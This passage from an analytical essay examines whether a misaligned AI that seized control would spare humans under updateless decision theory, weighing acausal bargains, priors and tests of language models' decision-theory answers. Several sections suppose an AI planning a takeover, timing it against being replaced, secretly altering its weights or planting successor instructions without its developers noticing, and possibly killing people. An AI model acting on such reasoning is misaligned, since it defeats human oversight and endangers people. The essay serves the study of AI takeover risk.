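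Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save us. His wild guess was that insurance had a 35 percent chance of making a difference on his own views about the risk and a 20 percent chance on Soares's, assuming that kindness hasn't already secured most of what insurance could. Faville, who wasn't sure how many AIs would be updateless, guessed a 30 percent chance that some insurance trade would save us if nothing requiring fewer resources does. Greenblatt also conceded that insurance is a slightly crazy thing to want, since a civilisation could use the same galaxies to create more happy simulated lives.

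### What the AI would be paid to ignore

Greenblatt and Soares were arguing about civilisations, so applying their exchange to the winning AI is an inference. In the AI's case, X is the fact that it won. The AI can know this and use it in all its other decisions, such as where to put its factories. It only has to ignore X when deciding whether to spare humans.

If the AI ignores X in every world where it wins, it gives up whatever it would have gained in those worlds by taking the Earth. For this fact, Soares's test is therefore the same inequality that determined whether the bargain was worth making. On Matolcsi's terms, with *q* = 0.18 as before, the AI expects to give up 0.82 planets and receive 1.8, about twice what it loses.

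The payment may not reward the AI for ignoring facts other than its victory. Suppose the AI also learns that alignment was impossible for any civilisation like ours. Unless the humans who won also test what it would do after learning this, they are offering nothing extra for ignoring it, and the AI should take the Earth.

Correlated failure weakens this bargain less than it weakens the pool. The pool can help a failed planet only if somebody really survived elsewhere. A logically updateless AI can also count resources it would receive in a world where the shared fact turned out the other way. In the last row of the table, an AI that has won knows that no survivors exist anywhere. Yet if its prior leaves the shared fact open, *q* is one half, and the AI weighs five planets in expectation against half a planet and spares humans. The difficulty is then on the side of humans who win, because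 they would have to give up resources for the sake of people in a world that was never possible. Faville noticed a similar split in motives. He thought agents who want more resources would readily trade with partners who turn out not to exist, but that agents seeking insurance might insist on partners who do.

The smoker comparison is less favourable to humans than it first appears, because the AI that has won corresponds to one of the healthy people he is asking for money. It already knows it has no tumour, and humans can only argue that it would have joined the agreement before it knew. A civilisation that dreads extinction would accept poor odds for some protection against it, but an AI whose utility is linear in planets would join only if the expected return were positive. Greenblatt's reply to the smoker, that he should have joined at ten, helps humans only if the AI judges its policy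 from a state of knowledge in which it could still have lost.

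## How far back the prior could be placed, and what would justify it

Greenblatt sent the smoker back to age ten, before he had started smoking. It is less clear how far back an AI should go. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked the same question about himself. He thought it obvious that you should commit to something like updateless decision theory from now on if you can, so he was happy to judge his decisions from what he knew in 2012. He was much less sure about going back further. He could go back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, to an idealised version of his first coherent state of knowledge, to being "mostly ignorant about the content of my values", or even to not knowing basic arithmetic.

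A commenter quoted this passage under Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The commenter's main hope was that a finished version of the updateless theory would send an AI "all the way back", to a point where it is unsure which agent it is. The commenter considered this the most plausible way for decision theory to help humans, but did not call it likely.

For an AI, Christiano's questions suggest three starting points, and one can add a fourth in which the AI does not know that it exists. (Ignorance of arithmetic raises the problems of early logical priors again.)

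| Starting point | Is the AI's victory still open? | What else the AI has to honour |
|---|---|---|
| The day it adopts updateless reasoning | Only if it adopts before it wins | Any other deal that looked good that day |
| Its first coherent state | Yes | Deals that looked good only because it knew so little |
| Before it knows its own goals, or which agent it is | Yes | The claims of every goal it might have had |
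| Before it knows that it exists | Yes | Whatever would have made its makers more likely to run it |

An AI that becomes updateless before it tries to take over doesn't yet know who will win. If *q* is 0.18 then, Matolcsi's offer gives it a reason to bind itself. If it becomes updateless only after winning, *q* is already zero in its prior, and it takes the Earth just as an updating AI would.

Matolcsi's timetable in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is odd because the AI rewrites its code only after taking over, when it still can't tell whether its victory is real or simulated. It has to finish the rewriting before it makes itself much smarter or learns enough to tell. If it starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it forfeits the planets offered as a reward. He expects the AI to grow surer that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate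 so much of it, but by then it can no longer harm anyone. Humans who offer these terms partly choose where the AI's prior is placed, since they reward only an AI that decides while it is still ignorant.

The first coherent state is the earliest point at which the AI's beliefs and goals fit together well enough for it to choose a policy. At that point, the takeover is some way off, and the AI may not yet know how competent its makers are. But if the prior is placed there, the AI also has to honour offers that rest on beliefs it has since found to be wrong. Suppose that early on it thought there was a 10 percent chance that nearby aliens would give it 20 planets for leaving untouched a piece of the solar system worth one planet to it. It later surveys the whole neighbourhood and finds nobody. By its early beliefs, the policy had an expected gain of 2 planets and an expected loss of 0.9, so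 the AI still leaves the piece untouched.

One commenter on updatelessness proposed a milder rule, under which an agent does what it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation earlier with its present intelligence. This rule eliminates the more foolish commitments. But it is worse for humans if alignment turns out to be impossible, since an AI that keeps its present intelligence will presumably work out again that alignment is impossible.

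The AI's goals may have changed since its first coherent state. Contributors to LessWrong have disagreed about whether an updateless agent combines its earlier knowledge with its present goals, or goes back to its earlier goals as well. If this AI's earlier goals were closer to what its makers intended, going back to them could oblige it to do far more for humans than spare them.

### Not knowing which agent one is

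An AI that doesn't know which agent it is has a reason to spare humans even if *q* is zero. Suppose you are choosing a policy for an AI that is certain to win, without knowing whether you will be the AI or one of the people it defeats. If the policy is to spare humans, you lose one planet if you are the AI and keep your life if you are human. Most ways of weighing these outcomes favour sparing humans, and nobody in a world where humans win has to give anything up in return.

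But there is no agreed way to weigh different agents' utilities against each other. One could scale each agent's utility so that its best possible outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0. Losing one planet would then count for almost nothing to a paperclip AI with 10^20 of them. If one instead adds up utilities across the agents that might exist, and most of those want paperclips, their combined losses could outweigh what the other agents gain. One LessWrong contributor noted that this kind of updatelessness requires combining utilities without a standard method, and that this makes the theory look more like ethics than decision theory.

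The same contributor used an example to show that ordinary updatelessness already comes close to this. In one world lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in another it is the reverse. In the lollipop world, a paperclip maker meets a lollipop maker, who says she would have given him all her resources in the paperclip world if he would do the same for her in this one. Suppose each has one unit of resources, which makes 100 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one, and the two worlds were equally likely. A paperclip maker who never shares gets 1 paperclip in the lollipop world and 100 in the paperclip world, an average of 50.5. One who accepts the swap gets 0 and 200, an average of 100. An updateless paperclip maker therefore gives away everything he has in the lollipop world, even though he knew throughout that he wanted paperclips.

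An AI that went back this far would be obliged to do something for every goal it might have had, including making staples or filling the Earth with insects. It would also owe something to agents who want humans dead. What humans got would depend on how much weight those other goals had and how many resources the AI would need to satisfy them all together.

Another commenter under Soares's post doubted that any AI would make itself this ignorant. An AI presumably becomes updateless after it knows whether it shares its makers' goals, and by then it has nothing to gain from ignoring what it wants. The commenter added that other agents' actual goals may differ from the goals an agent thinks it might have had, which limits how much trade the method could bring about.

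### Insurance against never having existed

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argued more generally against placing the prior before one's own goals or existence. Some writers had suggested that agents should honour an idealised trade agreement among all the agents that might have existed, without updating on the fact that they do exist. He thought the argument for this only superficially resembled the argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because no existing agent ever gains by joining the agreement. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box ends up richer, and a causal decision theorist who sees such a problem coming would change its own decision theory to get the money.

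Armstrong builds up to this from counterfactual mugging. An agent that thinks about the puzzle in advance should turn itself into one that pays. But if an agent first hears of the puzzle when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails, it is lucky not to have committed itself, and Armstrong sees no benefit in undoing that luck. He then replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may be unsure of the product for a moment and could use that moment to commit to paying, but Armstrong thinks it should do the multiplication instead.

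An agent that already exists doesn't get even that moment. Suppose Omega tells you there was an even chance you would have been born with completely different values, which you find stupid. If simulations of both possible versions of you had met beforehand, they could have agreed that whichever was born would do something for the other's values. This agreement, which Armstrong calls "never-existence insurance", would have been worth making for the simulations, but it is never worth making for you because you already exist.

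He allows exceptions. You might be one of the simulations, or there might be a large network of agents who enforce the agreement. You might also believe that the worlds where you were never born exist and care what happens in them, in which case he regards the deal as ordinary acausal trade.

If this argument is applied to the AI, Matolcsi's bargain survives only where the AI existed for a while before it took over and could have insured itself against losing while the outcome was still uncertain. But the AI never had a chance to insure itself against having the goals it has. If it knew from its first moment that its makers could not achieve alignment, it was also too late to insure against that.

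Ignorance of one's own existence would have surprisingly large effects if an AI did adopt it. Suppose the makers run the AI with probability *s* if its policy is to spare humans and with probability *t* if its policy is to take everything, and that once running it is equally likely to win either way. Leave out any payment from humans who win. With *W* as everything it controls after a victory and *c* as the cost of sparing humans, sparing is the better policy when

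*s*(*W* − *c*) > *tW*, or (*s* − *t*)/*s* > *c*/*W*.

On Greenblatt's estimate that sparing humans takes less than a billionth of the AI's resources, the AI should spare them if this makes its makers even one part in a billion more likely to run it. If it made them 10 percent more likely, the AI would be willing to give up as much as 9 percent of the universe, a far better deal for humans than the ten-planet one. The deal fails if *s* equals *t*, as with the makers in Soares's argument, who release their AI blindly.

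*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives an example that makes this kind of reasoning look less attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless one, has an agent consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended one option or another. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So the theory tells him to have children, and he ends up much worse off than a man who takes his own existence as given and decides not to have them.

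An AI that spares humans so that its makers will have run it is in the same position as the son. It already exists, and it only has to decide whether to give up the planet.

### What having committed would justify

Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could motivate an agent that did not start out updateless to behave updatelessly, and looks for a reason the agent would accept by its current standards. Some of the reasons he considers would justify an AI in placing its prior only as far back as the day it adopted updateless reasoning, while others would justify an earlier prior.

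One reason for an agent to act on an earlier prior is that it can benefit from having made commitments. An agent that follows some ordinary decision theory, X, can foresee situations where it would do better if it had already bound itself. It can't list them all in advance, so it makes one general commitment to act from then on in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to at that time. Stastny calls the resulting agent "Son of X". If Omega told it the result of the coin toss before it committed, it has no reason to pay. But it does have a reason to set aside anything it learns afterwards, which can include mathematics, because it can use the logical beliefs it held when it committed.

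This reason doesn't require the AI to care about more than one world. An AI that binds itself before the takeover doesn't know whether it will win, so it accepts a small loss if it wins in exchange for a larger gain if it loses, like someone buying insurance.

The decision theory the AI starts from also matters. Stastny imagines that Omega made its prediction before the agent became updateless. If the agent started as a causal decision theorist, it refuses to pay, because its commitment can't have caused an earlier prediction. If it started as an evidential decision theorist, it can still pay, because its commitment is evidence about what Omega predicted. Something similar could happen to the humans' bargain if the humans who win have only an old copy of the AI to judge it by, saved before it became updateless. An AI that started as a causal decision theorist would see no link between its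 commitment and their verdict, whereas one that started as an evidential decision theorist might.

Once an AI has chosen its starting point in this way, it will probably keep it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them. An AI that judges everything from its adoption-day prior has no reason to move to a later prior after it wins, because by the adoption-day prior this would only lose it the reward. It also has no reason to move to an earlier prior, since it could at best end up choosing the same policy, unless somebody rewards it for acting as though it had started earlier.

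*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the duty in a way that might extend it a little further back. It treats these puzzles as cases of something like cooperating with one's past self, and keeps that consideration separate from decision theory. An AI could feel bound to cooperate with its younger self even if that younger self had never made a commitment. But this extends the duty back only to the AI's first coherent state, because before that it had no past self to cooperate with.

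### What caring about other worlds would justify

An AI could also spare humans because it cares about what happens in other worlds. If it thinks that a human-win world really exists, and that its choice here is linked to what an AI like it receives there, then giving up one planet here to get ten there is a good trade. Stastny points out that this works even for agents "born into" a problem, who already know which side of it they are on. They only need enough confidence that there is a world where a counterpart was born on the other side. An orthodox causal decision theorist still refuses, because nothing it does here affects the other world.

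For an AI of this kind, the date of adoption doesn't matter. It can give weight to branches that split off 200 years ago, as Matolcsi wanted, even if it has always known which branch it is in. But it can't give weight to mathematically impossible worlds. Stastny finds it "nonsensical" to have preferences about them, for example about a world where an even digit of pi is odd.

The earlier example, which gave a 40 percent chance that alignment was within reach, shows how far these two reasons can diverge. We assume here that competent and incompetent makers are equally common across the older branches.

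| What the AI knows after winning | When it learned this | *q* if it relies on having committed | *q* if it cares about other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment was within reach, but its makers were incompetent | After adoption | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Alignment was within reach, but its makers were incompetent | Before adoption | 0.000001 | 0.45 |
| Alignment was out of reach | After adoption | 0.18 | 0 |
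| Alignment was out of reach | Before adoption | 0 | 0 |

Matolcsi's offer requires *q* above 0.09. An AI that relies on its commitment accepts only if it learned the bad news late. In the third row, it also accepts only if the humans it imagines winning would test for this. An AI that cares about other worlds accepts whenever alignment was achievable, regardless of the date. Neither AI accepts in the last row, and Stastny concludes that there may be no compelling reason to set aside a logical fact one knew from the start.

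He mentions a partial way round this, since there could be worlds where Omega bet on the opposite parity of the same digit, so that paying here is linked to a reward there. For alignment, the equivalent would be a world with the same mathematics in which somebody rewards AIs for sparing the losers. Aliens who found alignment easier might fit, as in the insurance pool, but humans who succeeded at something impossible would not.

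Stastny's other two reasons are harder to use. One is that the AI might suspect it is a simulation run by Omega, which he thinks gets complicated quickly. A simulation that uses little compute may not behave like the original superintelligence, and Omega could run the AI's algorithm but make it want staples instead of paperclips. The simulated AI would then not want to earn paperclips for the real one, which is a problem mainly for causal decision theorists.

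The last reason is dissatisfaction with every theory that updates. Stastny thinks most of its force comes from distrust of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you exist and find yourself where you are. Some combinations of anthropic and decision theories lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent can avoid relying on anthropic reasoning by drawing no conclusions from its own existence, so this is the only one of the four motives that could support the most ignorant starting point. But it doesn't determine which prior the agent should have there. A commenter also doubted that anyone can escape anthropics, since judging how likely a world is requires some view about how likely you were to find yourself in it.

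### Caring only about the actual world

None of this gives an AI a reason to honour the bargain if it cares only about the actual world and already knows which world that is. If it never committed to anything, it would see worlds where humans won as mere descriptions of things that didn't happen, and giving up a planet would gain it nothing in the actual world.

Wei Dai's 2009 procedure avoids the objection because it doesn't mark any of the possible programs as the actual world. An agent that follows the procedure sacrifices nothing by going back to an earlier prior, because it never stopped giving weight to the other worlds. But this only describes what such an agent already values, so it gives no reason to go back to an AI that values only the paperclips in its actual world.

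A comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives a more ambitious answer, using three agents. One knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, one believes it is even, and one has no idea. The agent who knows the digit is odd may dismiss the one who believes it is even as impossible, but the ignorant agent can't dismiss either. If the knowing agent has some reason to deal with the ignorant one, it therefore has to take account of any agreement the ignorant one would make with the agent who believes the digit is even. The commenter would replace a single policy "of mysterious origin" with many smaller contracts among agents who have reason to deal with each other.

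In the AI's case, the ignorant agent could be the AI before the contest, and the other two are the AI that won and the AI that lost. The AI that won has a reason to care what its earlier self would have agreed to if it made a commitment or wants to cooperate with its past self. If it cares only about actual paperclips and never bound itself, it has no more reason to defer to its earlier self than to the AI that lost. The objection therefore doesn't apply to an AI that committed before learning that it won, but it does rule out moving the prior further back, to a point of view more ignorant than the AI's before the contest.

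Wei Dai has his own doubts about functional decision theory. In another comment on the same post, he said he was content for people to call it a version of his updateless theory, but he did not endorse it as the best current candidate for how one ought to decide, or as the main basis for further research. He had declined to co-author the paper that presented it. He objected that it relies on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. He thought these might be unnecessary, because it may be enough to ask what one should expect on learning that the program gives a particular output.

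Schwarz raises the same difficulty and suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. This would let an AI consider both sparing and not sparing humans without contradicting any mathematics. But it wouldn't help the AI consider an aligned AI that mathematics rules out.

Schwarz's main disagreement with functional decision theory is about what counts as doing well. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain you will never be blackmailed again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Agents who refuse do better if one counts how rarely they are blackmailed, but worse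 than agents who pay if one compares only people who are facing blackmail.

He accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life would take account of how others respond to its dispositions. This is close to the argument for committing early, and it supports a starting point no earlier than the agent's construction. It doesn't support treating the father's decision as a reason for the son's, because the son's dispositions didn't cause it. The engineer also might not choose functional decision theory, since somebody might set out to punish agents who use it.

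Schwarz also thinks an engineer could get most of the benefit by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission refuses blackmail even under ordinary decision theory. The AI's equivalent would be a small preference for keeping bargains or for leaving people alive. An AI with such a preference would spare humans whatever its prior, so nobody would need to know how far back that prior was placed.

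### The price of an ignorant prior

Soto's complaint that updateless agents can get stuck with a bad prior applies more strongly the further back the prior comes from. But humans are not worse off merely because a very ignorant AI gives little weight to their existing at all. Suppose that, among worlds with humans and this AI, humans win in 20 percent and the AI in 80 percent. Under Matolcsi's offer, the AI then expects to gain 2 planets and give up 0.8. If it goes back to a prior that gave humans only a one in a million chance of ever existing, both numbers shrink by a factor of a million, and sparing humans is still the better policy.

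The harm comes from the other beings the prior includes. Nearly all of the prior now consists of worlds without humans. Suppose that one in 100,000 of those worlds contains beings who can predict what the AI would do here and would give it ten planets in exchange for grinding every rocky planet into sand. Their offer is worth 0.0001 planets in expectation, about 50 times the humans' offer of 0.000002. An AI that knew which beings exist would ignore them, but this one has to take their offer into account, so it grinds up the Earth.

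Some agents may nevertheless want to decide from as early a state as they can. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known to have committed to going straight forces the other to swerve, so both want to commit first, even before they have thought it through. Writers on decision theory call this a commitment race. An AI could commit early to sparing humans only for half a universe, while humans commit early to giving up no more than ten planets, and both then lose a bargain they would have liked. Soto has said he knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligences will end up with beliefs that let them coordinate well.

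A very ignorant agent may also fail to think of possibilities that matter. Stastny warns that carelessly going back to an early logical prior could go badly, and mentions "open-minded updatelessness", a 2023 proposal, as something to consider. Under this proposal, an agent that conceives of a possibility it had never thought of revises its prior to include it, then re-evaluates its policies from that prior. It still doesn't update on ordinary evidence, such as the fact that it won.

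Open-mindedness could decide whether an AI spares anyone. Suppose that when the AI became updateless, it assigned a probability of 0.7 to winning and 0.3 to humans winning, but had never considered that humans who won might reward mercy. Its best policy was to take everything. After winning, it comes across Matolcsi's proposal. If it isn't open-minded, it keeps its old policy, because no world in its prior contains anyone who would reward it. If it is open-minded, it goes back and estimates what share of those humans would have done so. If it settles on half, it expects to gain 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 planets from the bargain and give up 0.7, so it leaves the humans alone.

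The AI has to choose that one half when it already knows that it won and probably knows a good deal about the humans it defeated. If it judges from this knowledge that hardly any of them would have paid, it has used some of the evidence it was supposed to ignore. It may also think of rival buyers later, and it would have to account for them in the same way.

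## What a trained AI would already know when it became updateless

The agents in these puzzles start with a prior that somebody has written down. Wei Dai's decision algorithm, for instance, comes with a probability for each possible world. A neural network has no such list, only a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. It has a prior only in the sense that it may behave like an agent that has one. If it pays Omega in a puzzle about a coin but refuses in a puzzle about a digit of pi, or changes its answer when somebody rewords the question, no single prior describes its behaviour.

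A network doesn't have to be updateless, either. Updating and updateless agents behave alike for most purposes, so most training tasks reward them equally. An AI could win control of the world without its training having determined which kind it is.

The order in which a language model learns also limits how ignorant its starting point can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a first stage of training on data that includes public web pages, and a second stage that shapes the model's behaviour to fit the values its developer intends. The model's knowledge runs to May 2026. If later AIs learn in the same order, they will have read much of what people have written about alignment, very probably including the 2024 argument over this bargain, before they have goals coherent enough to choose a policy. To judge its policy from a state with stable goals but none of this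 knowledge, such an AI would have to invent a state it had never been in.

### How the disposition could arise

Training might make an AI updateless without anyone intending it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates the question of which decision theory is right from how to implement one in an AI. Implementation depends partly on how training assigns credit.

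Suppose developers train a network on thousands of rounds of counterfactual mugging, and Omega predicts the network's answer by running a copy of it. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks the network to pay, and paying leaves it $100 worse off than refusing. When the coin lands heads, nobody asks the network anything, so the $10,000 doesn't reinforce any choice about paying. Training that strengthens whatever did well in each round therefore teaches the network to refuse. If the developers instead train many different networks and keep the ones with the highest average winnings, they end up with networks that pay, because those win more on average.

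A network that learned to pay in this way would not have adopted updatelessness at a particular time or chosen a prior. How it acted after a takeover would depend on how it generalised from the cases in its training. If those cases were all coin tosses, it might treat its victory like the result of a toss but still use everything it had worked out about why alignment failed.

Text could have a similar effect. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of seven language models in early 2026, lists several reasons why models might agree about decision theory, including that people who write about it online may favour certain answers and that human raters may find those answers more thoughtful. The post also quotes a warning from a fundraising appeal for a Redwood Research project that AI companies give little thought to decision theory and could train their systems towards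 causal decision theory without noticing.

An AI might also be persuaded by argument to become updateless. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing whole policies is better than updating, because an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, by choosing to act on whatever it sees, while an updating agent cannot imitate every policy. But this comparison is made from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet seen anything. An AI that has already won would get no more paperclips in its own world by accepting the argument, so the argument is strongest for an AI that considers it early.

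An AI that is unsure which decision theory is right may choose based on the stakes. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes Brian Tomasik, who noticed that this could explain some people's answers to Newcomb's problem. Someone who is unsure would gain nearly a million dollars by taking one box if the argument for one-boxing is correct, but only a thousand by taking both if the argument for two-boxing is correct, so they might take one box without being convinced that it's right.

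The same reasoning applies to an AI that has won and is unsure whether it should judge from an earlier prior in which *q*, the weight of human-win worlds, was 0.18. On Matolcsi's terms, sparing humans gains 0.98 planets on average if the updateless theory is right and loses one planet if it is wrong. An AI that averages these two outcomes, weighted by probability, spares humans if it thinks the updateless theory is slightly more than 50 percent likely to be right. On Greenblatt's terms, a 6 percent chance is enough. This assumes that a planet gained under one theory counts the same as a planet lost under the other, which an AI need not accept.

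### A causal agent that rewrites itself

An AI that starts out following causal decision theory has a reason of its own to change. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Somebody copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other at time 4. At time 1 the agent sees that both copies will inherit any change it makes, so it turns itself into a cooperator to get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, each copy reasons at time 3 that it can no longer affect the other, and that defecting gets it more whatever the other does. Neither rewrites itself, and both get 1. The agent wanted the same thing at time 1 and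 at time 3, but by time 3 it could no longer cause the other copy to cooperate.

A causal agent generally has reason to turn itself into Stastny's "Son of X", an agent bound by whatever it would have committed to at the moment of the change. The new agent does well in problems where somebody predicts or copies it after that moment, but does as badly as before in problems that began earlier.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can cost an agent money in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has obtained the agent's original code and can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself.

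An agent that used this chance to make itself refuse would be safe, because the researcher could predict the change from its original code. But the causal agent thinks the researcher's prediction concerns a separate copy, whose choices it can't influence. It therefore thinks nothing it does now will affect whether the virus arrives, and if the virus does arrive, paying is cheaper than refusing. So it leaves itself unchanged and loses $100 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

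An agent that chooses a whole policy but considers only what that policy causes is updateless about what it observes, yet it still pays in Retro Blackmail. An AI could therefore be updateless and still ignore any bargain that depends on an old prediction.

A causal AI that is unsure of winning rewrites itself to keep the bargain with humans only if it expects them to read weights saved after the rewrite, because only then does the rewrite cause the reward. The rewrite has no effect on an older copy of the weights, or on a rerun of history that starts before the rewrite, like the one Matolcsi's simulators would run.

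The AI would also disregard humans in branches that split off before the rewrite, since nothing it does can reach them. That excludes the civilisations that diverged from ours 200 years ago, which Matolcsi wanted to count. Branches that split off after the rewrite still count because they contain the rewrite's effects. To bargain with an AI like this, humans would have to keep saving its latest weights right up to the contest, and the AI would have to expect them to.

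### The date of the change

The table covers four moments at which an AI might become updateless. In each case, the AI judges its policy from what it knows at that moment. The values of *q* are invented for illustration. Assuming perfect prediction, sparing humans is the better policy if *q* is above 1/11 on Matolcsi's terms or 1/101 on Greenblatt's.

| When the AI becomes updateless | What it already knows | Illustrative *q* | Matolcsi's terms | Greenblatt's terms |
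|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing | 0.5 | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| After training on human text | What people have written, including about alignment | 0.18 | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| While weighing a takeover | Also its own abilities and the safeguards it faces | 0.05 | Takes everything | Spares humans |
| After winning | That it won | 0 | Takes everything | Takes everything |

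No AI is ever in the state described in the first row. Before training, a network is a set of random numbers with no beliefs or goals, so the even chance would have to come from someone's idea of how to represent ignorance. An AI that later adopted this prior would be reasoning from a point before its first coherent state, so it would also have to consider the claims of all the other beings it once knew nothing about.

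The second row is more realistic and still favours humans. Human writing contains much evidence about how competent AI developers are, but it doesn't reveal who wins. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of a takeover would make *q* 0.65, and the one he attributed to Soares would make it 0.15. Both are high enough even for Matolcsi's ten planets. Even an AI that took Soares's more specific view, that humans have almost no chance in the remaining branches, could use 0.15 when binding itself, because it wouldn't yet know whether that view was correct.

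The third value depends on how long the AI can afford to wait. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose, so it might attempt a takeover with a 30 percent chance of success, which would make its *q* 0.7. An AI that can safely wait until it is 99.5 percent sure of success has a *q* of 0.005 when it acts, which is too low on either set of terms. Humans would therefore do best striking a last-minute bargain with an AI in a hurry, although such an AI may also be more willing to kill people on its way to power.

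The patient AI would have reached a different decision earlier. When it began to wait, it might have thought there was an 18 percent chance that humans would discover its plans or correct its goals before it was ready. If it had become updateless then, it would keep the bargain no matter how sure of success it later became. Without an earlier commitment, it would no longer accept a deal on Matolcsi's terms once it was about 91 percent sure that it would win, or on Greenblatt's terms once it was about 99 percent sure.

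An AI in the second or third row doesn't need logical updatelessness. It is uncertain about the outcome, so it can bind itself as insurance. It might build a successor that leaves the Earth alone, and give that successor control of whatever the AI wins. The successor can then leave the Earth alone even if it later proves that alignment was never possible, without having to imagine different mathematics. But if the AI expected humans to test its conduct only in worlds where alignment was feasible, it might write an exception into the successor's goals for the case where alignment was impossible.

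Binding itself is harder for an AI under human supervision. If a misaligned AI changes its own weights or plants instructions for a successor, its developers may notice and find out what it was planning. It may prefer to wait until it is safe from them, but by then *q* is close to zero. A private resolution carries less risk, but it works only if the humans can find it in the weights after they win and the AI can be sure that its later self will keep it.

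An AI that first considers the question after winning is in the last row, and it spares humans only if it has a separate reason to go back, such as caring about other branches. This order of events is plausible. Matolcsi expects the AI to stop and think before it launches its probes, and it may leave its decision theory until then.

### What tests of current models measure

Nobody has yet published a measurement of how updateless language models are. Existing tests mainly measure whether a model favours evidential or causal decision theory. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts their finding that models better at decision-theoretic reasoning were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. So were models that did better on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects,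 and in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, DTBench, which has two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first has 407 questions with correct answers, about situations in which somebody predicts the model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself. The second has 130 questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, notes that the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers and leaves them out of its scores.

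Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of the first set right, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. So the strongest models can already work out what each theory recommends. If an AI failed to keep the bargain, it probably wouldn't be because it couldn't follow the argument.

Anthropic used the questions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that card, describes the results as a nearly perfect trend, in which models that understand decision theory better also choose the evidential answer more often. It adds that Claude Mythos scored almost the maximum for understanding but was not close to endorsing every evidential answer, and that Opus 4.7, when asked directly, says it does not endorse evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, also has a section on decision theory. The contents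 lists of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and its card for Opus 5, published in July, include no such section.

The trend is at most very weak evidence that models are becoming more updateless. One of the people who built the dataset explained in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that evidential and functional decision theory agree on almost all of its questions. Only a few cases, including counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, separate evidential reasoners who update from updateless ones.

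Even some of these cases are ambiguous. Soares and Fallenstein describe XOR blackmail under another name. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't.

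An evidential reasoner who has received the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An AI with this policy loses $100.2 million on average, since it pays whenever there is no scandal, while an AI that refuses loses only $0.6 million. An updateless agent therefore refuses, but so does a causal agent, because paying can't prevent a scandal that has already happened. If a model refuses, we can't tell which of the two it resembles. Counterfactual mugging is more informative, since only the updateless agent pays.

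Emery Cooper, another of the dataset's creators, reviewed the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer and set aside 16 that also measured something else. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent with causal leanings. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer but may only reflect its view of what assistants owe their users.

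That left 17 questions. On 13, updateless theories agree with the evidential answer, so the model's answers went against both. On two, updateless theories disagree with evidential reasoning that updates. One was unclear, and one mentioned evidential decision theory by name. Two answers are far too few to show a leaning, and the count doesn't include questions where the model sided with the updating theory against the updateless one.

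The informal test of seven models in early 2026 is even weaker evidence about updating. All seven, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and versions of Claude and ChatGPT, took one box in Newcomb's problem. But the player in that problem chooses before seeing what is in the closed box and so has no unwelcome observation to disregard, whereas an AI that has won is more like someone who has already looked inside.

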